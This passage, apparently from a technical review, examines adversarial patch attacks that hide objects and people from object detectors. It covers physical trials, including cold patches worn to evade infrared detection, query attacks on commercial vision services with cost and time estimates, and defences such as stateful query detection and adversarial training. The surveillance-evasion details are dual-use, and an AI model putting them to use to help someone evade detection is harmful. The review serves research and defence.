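To test PatchBandit in print, MohajerAnsari and colleagues optimised one patch entirely in simulation and photographed it on bottles. Without the patch, YOLOv5 detected a bottle with confidence above 0.90.

| Bottle | Distance | Angle | Top prediction with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 cm | 0° | chair, 0.59 |
| Original | 50 cm | 10° | TV monitor, 0.35 |
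| Second | 54 cm | 0° | bottle, 0.41, wrong box |
| Third | 54 cm | 0° | bottle, 0.81, wrong box |

The patch changed the top label in two of the four conditions, both with the original bottle. For the two new bottles, the detector still returned "bottle", so an alarm set to respond to any bottle at 0.4 or above would have gone off. Those two scores also fail the paper's digital test, which requires 0.10 or less. For the original bottle, the table lists only the top prediction, so a weaker "bottle" box may have remained. The paper describes the pilot as evidence of transfer to new objects and viewpoints, but neither new bottle's label changed, and the largest change of angle was 10 degrees. In a separate example, a printed patch changed the detector's output from a bicycle at 0.95 to a motorbike at 0.36.

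For ColorFD, Guo and colleagues cut squares from paper available in 75 colours and stuck them on four metal model aircraft, at the positions found by the digital search. The paper colours differed slightly from the digital ones, and placing the squares by hand on curved surfaces shifted some of them. YOLOv5u still did not detect any of the four aircraft.

This supports the idea that plain squares tolerate small errors, since they have no fine pattern to lose. But the camera's position and angle were fixed. Four successes out of four would also occur one time in 16 even if the patches worked only half the time, and the physical results include no comparison with randomly placed paper squares.

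BBNP, the generator-based attack, has "Physical" in its title, but Lapid and colleagues report only digital tests and leave real-world trials to future work.

### Cold patches on people

UPPA's physical trial is larger. The attack searches for one layout of smooth-edged cold areas that should work on many people. Particle swarm optimisation tests 50 layouts at the start and 50 more in each of ten rounds, for a total of 550. It scores each layout on the whole image set in several simulated views. Hu and colleagues then built the best layout from cooling patches that stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours, put them inside a raincoat and photographed the wearer outdoors with an infrared camera. The target detector was YOLOv3.

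| Distance | Images | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m | 23 | 100% |
| 5.6 m | 31 | 100% |
| 6.0 m | 37 | 100% |
| 6.6 m | 33 | 96.8% |
| 7.2 m | 37 | 96.6% |
| 7.8 m | 34 | 87.1% |
| 8.4 m | 37 | 85.3% |

The paper gives an overall success rate of 92.59%, slightly lower than these rows imply. The last four percentages fit 30 of 31, 28 of 29, 27 of 31 and 29 of 34 images, so the calculation apparently left out some images. If so, the table shows 205 successes out of 216, or 94.9%, while 92.59% would be 200 out of 216. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

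More surprisingly, the attack did better outdoors than in simulation, where UPPA hid only 62.4% of people from YOLOv3 on the main test dataset, FLIR. The outdoor scenes may have been easier, or the real patches may have covered more of the body than the simulated ones. Testing the same cold patches in a random layout would help separate the effect of the search from that of covering the body, but the table of physical results doesn't include such a test. This control matters because large blocks can hide most people even when placed at random, as in the HOTCOLD Block tests.

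The study's digital tests also extend the earlier comparison of detector types by including several models of each. On FLIR, UPPA succeeded on 75% to 90% of people against three two-stage detectors, 42% to 86% against four one-stage detectors and 20% to 23% against two transformers. This order was less consistent on other datasets. On LLVIP, a set of night scenes, both transformers were easier to fool than three of the four one-stage detectors.

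### A strip on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera can put the pattern on the lens instead of the object. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues, 2024) uses a single translucent coloured strip against a YOLOv5 model trained on Chinese traffic signs. The attack searches for the strip's position, colour, width and opacity with particle swarm optimisation and EOT.

Indoors, the attack succeeded in 78.2% of 1,630 frames showing two identical signs and 96.3% of 4,772 frames showing two different ones. The outdoor test used real signs and 2,624 frames, at distances of 4 to 12 metres and three angles. The paper's text gives the outdoor success rate as 83.31%, but a comparison table gives 88.31%. The average over the 27 combinations of distance and angle is 83.7%, which supports the lower figure.

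Part of the indoor gap may come from how the paper defines success. A sign counts as hidden only if its label appears nowhere in the output, so when two signs are identical, detecting either one makes both count as failures.

The frames come from videos of a few signs, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent frames would. The success rate also varied irregularly with distance: viewed straight on, it was 57% at 4 metres, 100% at 5 metres and 60% at 6 metres. A sign moving in and out of the area behind the strip might produce that pattern, but blur from distance would not.

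It is also unclear how much the search contributes. In digital tests, colour made little difference, and a strip covering 30% of the image width at medium opacity succeeded 99.3% of the time after about 14 queries. Outdoors, Tiliwalidi and colleagues used strips covering 10% to 30% of the width, but they report no comparable footage with a randomly chosen strip.

In all four physical trials, the attackers searched for patches on image files, using a detector they ran themselves. Searching through a real camera would mean making a physical copy of every candidate patch. Someone without a copy of the detector would need a service that accepts uploaded images and returns scores.

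### Commercial services that detect objects

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, name api4ai and Clarifai as examples of such services and point out that vision services often return their few highest confidence scores. But they did not attack either service. Their experiments add noise to whole images and target a classifier they ran themselves.

Borkar and Chen (2021), in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, tested commercial detection services. They used a free online tool to lay translucent white over parts of weapon photographs. If the service still recognised the weapon, they made the overlay stronger and tried again. If it did not, they looked for the weakest overlay that still prevented recognition. They ran the test twice, once with areas chosen by the tool and once with areas they picked at random.

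| Service | Success | Average queries, tool's choice | Average queries, own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 52% | 4 | 3 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 36% | 5 | 4 |
| Sightengine | 9% | 4 | 2 |
| PicPurify | 2% | 3 | no success |

Borkar and Chen suggest that the attack succeeded less often against the last two services because they specialise in finding weapons. The 9% cannot be exact, since 9% of the 50 images used per service is four and a half images. A wrong label also counted as a success, as when Google's service labelled a weapon as a hat.

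These results show that two general-purpose services made mistakes on crudely altered images in 2021. They are weak evidence about query-based patches, since the search adjusted only the strength of the overlay. The tool also selects areas by colour, so the overlay need not form a single compact patch. None of the studies discussed here optimised an opaque patch by querying a commercial object detector, and none tested such a service on photographs of a printed patch.

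### Services that label whole images

Attacks have had higher success rates against labelling services, which list what an image contains. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2018 that Google's service returned a list whose length varied from image to image, with scores that did not behave like probabilities. They still got it to label a picture of skiers as a dog, using an altered image that looked much like the original to a person.

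Later attacks needed very few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) changed the top label from Google's service on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries. It designed the changes mainly with 20 surrogate models rather than with the queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) needed about 10 to 20 queries on services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, using only the returned labels.

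Both attacks make small changes across the whole image and succeed if the top label changes, which is easier than hiding an object from a detector. The Google service attacked in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) is a pornography detector, not an object detector.

Small changes may not survive an upload if the service compresses the image. Panebianco and colleagues saved attacked images as JPEG files and counted how many lost less than 0.05 of the classifier's confidence in the false label. Only 15.3% of images from Square Attack passed, and at most 2% from two attacks that make finer changes. Their own attack, which smooths its changes, reached 18.7%. They suggest that coarser changes survive better. If so, plain squares should also survive better than finely patterned patches. They leave printed tests to future work.

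### Prices and request limits

The price of queries would not prevent most of these searches. In September 2025, Google Cloud listed object localisation, which finds objects in an image, at $2.25 per 1,000 requests after a free monthly allowance, with a lower rate for heavy use. The table applies the $2.25 rate to the query counts given earlier, assuming 1,000 free requests.

Request limits affect how long an attack takes. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists limits for face services, which may differ from those for object detection. The last column uses the default limit for Azure's paid face service, ten requests a second.

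| Search | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBandit, one image, YOLOv5 | 1,079 | $0.18 | 2 minutes |
| BBNP, one image per candidate | 110,000 | $245 | 3 hours |
| BBNP, eight images per candidate | 880,000 | $1,978 | 1 day |
| Sparse-RS, universal patch | 3,000,000 | $6,748 | 3.5 days |

With ten simulated views per image, the eight-image version of BBNP would cost up to about $20,000 and take ten days. Even the 110,000-query version without extra views would take almost four days at the 20 requests a minute that Azure's free face tier allows.

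## What can a detector's operator do against this kind of search?

An operator can return less information for each query, detect the search while it runs, or make the finished patch fail. The first two help only if the attacker queries the operator's own detector. If the attacker has searched on a copy of the model, only defences against the patch itself still work.

### Rounding, noise and withheld scores

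A score-based search relies on small differences between scores, so the operator can hinder it by rounding the scores, adding noise to them or leaving them out. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, call truncation and noise easy defences against score-based attacks on classifiers. How well they work against patches depends largely on whether the attacker works on one image or many.

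Suppose a service adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. To compare two patches whose true scores differ by 0.02 on one image, an attacker would need about 50 queries per patch instead of one, which would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.01. The noise hinders a search for a universal patch much less, because that search already averages over many images. In the earlier example, where the effect of a change varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.10, the noise would increase the number of images needed by only half.

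Rounding has a similar weakness. If the service rounds to one decimal place, a fall from 0.84 to 0.82 on one image doesn't show, because both scores are returned as 0.8. But if scores fall by 0.02 across many images, about one in five crosses a rounding boundary and drops by 0.1, so the average returned score still falls by about 0.02.

The same noise also harms honest users, because a person with a true score of 0.55 would fall below a threshold of 0.5 in about 16% of frames. An operator who controls the model can add randomness inside it instead. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites a finding that randomising a classifier's hidden features resists query attacks better than randomising its inputs, with little loss of accuracy.

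Withholding scores altogether is a stronger step. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested NES against classifiers with and without scores, and also tested HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which needs only labels. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to produce a chosen wrong label.

| Images | NES with scores | NES with labels only | HSJA, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
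| CIFAR-10 (small) | 1,961 | 6,447 | 957 |
| ImageNet | 10,213 | over 100,000 | 12,625 |

Without scores, NES needed at least three times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and about ten times as many on ImageNet. But HSJA, which doesn't use scores, needed roughly as many queries as NES with scores, or fewer. The comparison is approximate because the two attacks limit the change to the image in different ways, but it suggests that withholding scores mainly hinders attacks that depend on them.

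### What boxes and labels still allow

BlackCAtt, the attack by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, shows that this also holds for object detectors. Its basic versions use only boxes and labels. They find the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the detection. They then try adding noise to the pixels in this set that lie outside the box, to those inside it, and to the whole set, and reduce the noise as far as they can while the attack still works.

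The tests of BlackCAtt used YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR on COCO photographs in which the detector found exactly one object. On YOLOv11, three versions of the attack removed 28% to 33% of detections while keeping the visible change small by a standard perceptual measure. Noise around the edge of the box removed 10%, and noise over the whole image removed 0.3%. Finding the pixel set without scores takes many queries, about 2,125 per image.

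These attacks spread faint noise over selected pixels of an image file instead of making a patch, and nobody could wear or print the result in the same form. They show that a search can make progress without scores, but not how many queries a printable patch would need.

The minimal pixel sets extended outside the box in 62% of cases on YOLOv11, 63% on RT-DETR and 75% on Faster R-CNN. An operator who inspects only the area inside each box could therefore miss changes that affect the detection.

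### Limiting and recognising queries

A request limit slows a search without changing what the detector returns. PatchBandit's median of 1,079 queries on YOLOv5 would take 54 minutes at 20 requests a minute, or 11 days at 100 a day. At 100 a day, BBNP's minimum of 110,000 queries would take three years. But either limit would block a customer who sends one camera frame per second, which requires 86,400 requests a day. An attacker can also spread the queries across several accounts.

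An operator can try to detect the search itself by looking for the many similar images an attacker has to send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this approach, called stateful detection. As *AdvQDet* (2024) describes it, the system keeps a list of past queries and compares each new query with its closest match in the list.

Storing and comparing whole images would be slow, so Blacklight stores a fingerprint of each:

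1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that faint changes disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and slide a window of 20 or 50 numbers along it.
3. Turn the contents of each window into a hash, a code that an outsider cannot reverse, using a secret value.
4. Keep 50 of the hashes, and flag the query if more than 25 match those of an earlier one.

In tests on four classification tasks, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. Storing fingerprints for a million queries takes about 2 GB. Li and colleagues recommend rejecting suspicious queries instead of banning accounts, because a banned attacker can switch to another account and a false alarm would lock out an honest user. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, none of the standard attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

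A search for an image-specific patch should be easy to recognise in this way. A patch of 120 by 120 pixels in a 416 by 416 image changes about a tenth of the windows, so around 45 of the 50 hashes should stay the same between trials. This is only a calculation, since the published tests of these stateful systems used classifiers, not detectors.

Object detectors also receive many similar images from honest users, especially from fixed cameras. Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and camera stills to measure the problem. They also propose a second check, applied once a run of similar queries has reached 15. A statistical test looks for a dependence between successive scores, which a search creates because each trial builds on earlier responses. These are their average results on ImageNet:

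| System | Attack queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| Two-step system | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. The second check removed most of them, but it may be less reliable on continuous video, because a person's score can rise steadily as they approach the camera and successive scores then depend on one another. Lee and colleagues had no false alarms on 100 sequences of successive camera stills, but they did not test a detector on moving people.

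Their system recognised attacks on ImageNet after an average of 45 queries. That is about 4% of PatchBandit's median query count on YOLOv5 and 25% of the 177 queries that MohajerAnsari and colleagues needed on Faster R-CNN. Detection after 45 queries would be too late to stop the infrared ellipses that succeeded after two or three attempts.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues) found weaknesses in several recent systems that had been reported as completely resistant. Adding random cropping of the input reduced attack success by up to 26.5%, so stateful detection probably works better in combination with other defences. Storage also limits how long the system can keep query records. At 25 frames per second, one camera produces 2.16 million images a day, or about 4 GB of Blacklight fingerprints. If operators delete old records,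 the system can no longer compare an attacker's new queries with the deleted ones.

### When the attacker has a private copy

None of these measures affects a search on the attacker's own computer. For all three detectors, Navaratnarajah and colleagues used model files that anyone can download. A private copy returns every score, has no request limit and keeps no record for the operator to inspect. The operator's detector first receives an image of the patch when someone wears it in front of the camera. By then the search is over, so there is no sequence of trial images to recognise and it is too late to hide the scores.

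Ali and colleagues point out that stateful systems do not target attacks that send no queries to the protected model, and Blacklight leaves attacks that use substitute models to other defences. An attacker with the model's weights could also use gradients and would not need a query-based search.

Training the detector on private data makes an exact copy harder to obtain, but patches made on a different detector can still transfer. BBNP's patches did, though they had much less effect than on the detector they were made on. Keeping the weights private may therefore weaken the attack without stopping it.

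### Repairing the image before detection

Defences against the finished patch work no matter where the attacker made it. The tests below used patches made with gradients and full access to the detector, not patches found through queries. Gradients usually produce stronger patches, which makes the tests demanding in that respect, but the tests do not show whether a defence would detect ColorFD's plain squares.

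*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) repairs the image with a diffusion model. The model divides the image into a checkerboard and redraws half the squares from their surroundings, then redraws the other half from the original image. A second step compares the redrawn image with the original and replaces the pixels that changed most. The operator needs no example of the patch, but does need a diffusion model trained on similar images.

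Ma and colleagues tested YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR on INRIA, with three kinds of hiding patch.

| Average over the detectors | Clean images | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP at IoU 0.5 | 0.939 | 0.686 | 0.893 |
| Average recall | 0.718 | 0.627 | 0.667 |

DisPatch recovered 82% of the loss in mAP but only 44% of the loss in recall, which is averaged here over several IoU thresholds. The defended detector therefore still misses some people or places their boxes less accurately. On clean images, the defence slightly raised mAP and slightly lowered recall.

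The DisPatch defence was also tested on video of a printed patch about 30 centimetres square. Without a defence, the patch hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the lighting. With DisPatch, this fell to 17% to 26%. A person counted as hidden if no matching box scored above 0.9, so an operator using a lower threshold would have missed fewer people with or without DisPatch.

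Repairing one image takes 0.32 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A camera running at 25 frames per second would need eight such processors to keep up, and Ma and colleagues recommend the method mainly for recorded footage.

An attacker who knows about the repair step can also design a patch to survive it. Ma and colleagues added a term to the patch's objective to do this, but the new patches were weaker, and the defended YOLOv3 kept an mAP above 0.90 against the patterned type. Other removal methods did worse in *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the attack to each defence. Faster R-CNN's AP under attack was 37.3 without a defence, 57.1 with SAC and 64.4 with Jedi. In Ma and colleagues' tests, where the attack did not account for Jedi, Faster R-CNN reached 84.2 with it. The two set-ups differ, but the gap is a reason not to rely on tests against attackers who are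 unaware of the defence.

### Masking with a guarantee

A certified defence has a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide certain objects. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) covers one side of a vertical or horizontal line through the image, repeats this for many lines, runs the detector on every masked version, and then removes duplicate boxes. Some masks cover the whole patch but leave enough of the object visible for the detector to find it. The proof applies whether the attacker uses queries or gradients, even if the attacker knows the defence.

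ObjectSeeker's guarantee assumes one patch per image, but Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person. Under these attacks, Faster R-CNN and DETR had an average mAP of 0.704 without a defence and 0.497 with ObjectSeeker. On clean images, ObjectSeeker reduced mAP from 0.954 to 0.901. It also has to run the detector again for each mask.

DetectorGuard uses a similar guarantee to raise an alarm. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it separately estimates where objects are and raises the alarm if the detector's boxes don't account for them. This has almost no effect on accuracy for clean images, but someone still has to find out what the patch is hiding.

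### Training the detector on patches

Adversarial training includes attacked images in the training data so that the detector learns to find the objects anyway. PBCAT places small patches on objects, keeps the parts where the gradient is largest, and adds faint noise to the whole image. When Faster R-CNN was trained with ordinary square patches alone, its AP under attack was 35.4, slightly lower than with normal training. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8, and selecting parts of the patch by gradient raised it to 77.6.

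The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on INRIA, against patches made by the method of Thys and colleagues. DN-DETR is a transformer detector.

| Detector | Normal training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 77.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 56.3 |

The gain on FCOS is only 4 points. The 28-point gain highlighted in the paper is measured against an earlier form of adversarial training that had made FCOS more vulnerable to these patches. Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO model.

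Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT reduced its AP on clean images from 96.2 to 95.4. The method adds no step when the detector is in use, and it takes about as much computation as normal training, though it starts from an adversarially trained network. Patches made on other models, including those from Hu and colleagues' BigGAN attack, had almost no effect on detectors trained with PBCAT. An operator who retrains a public model this way therefore gains some protection from attackers who developed their patches on the original.
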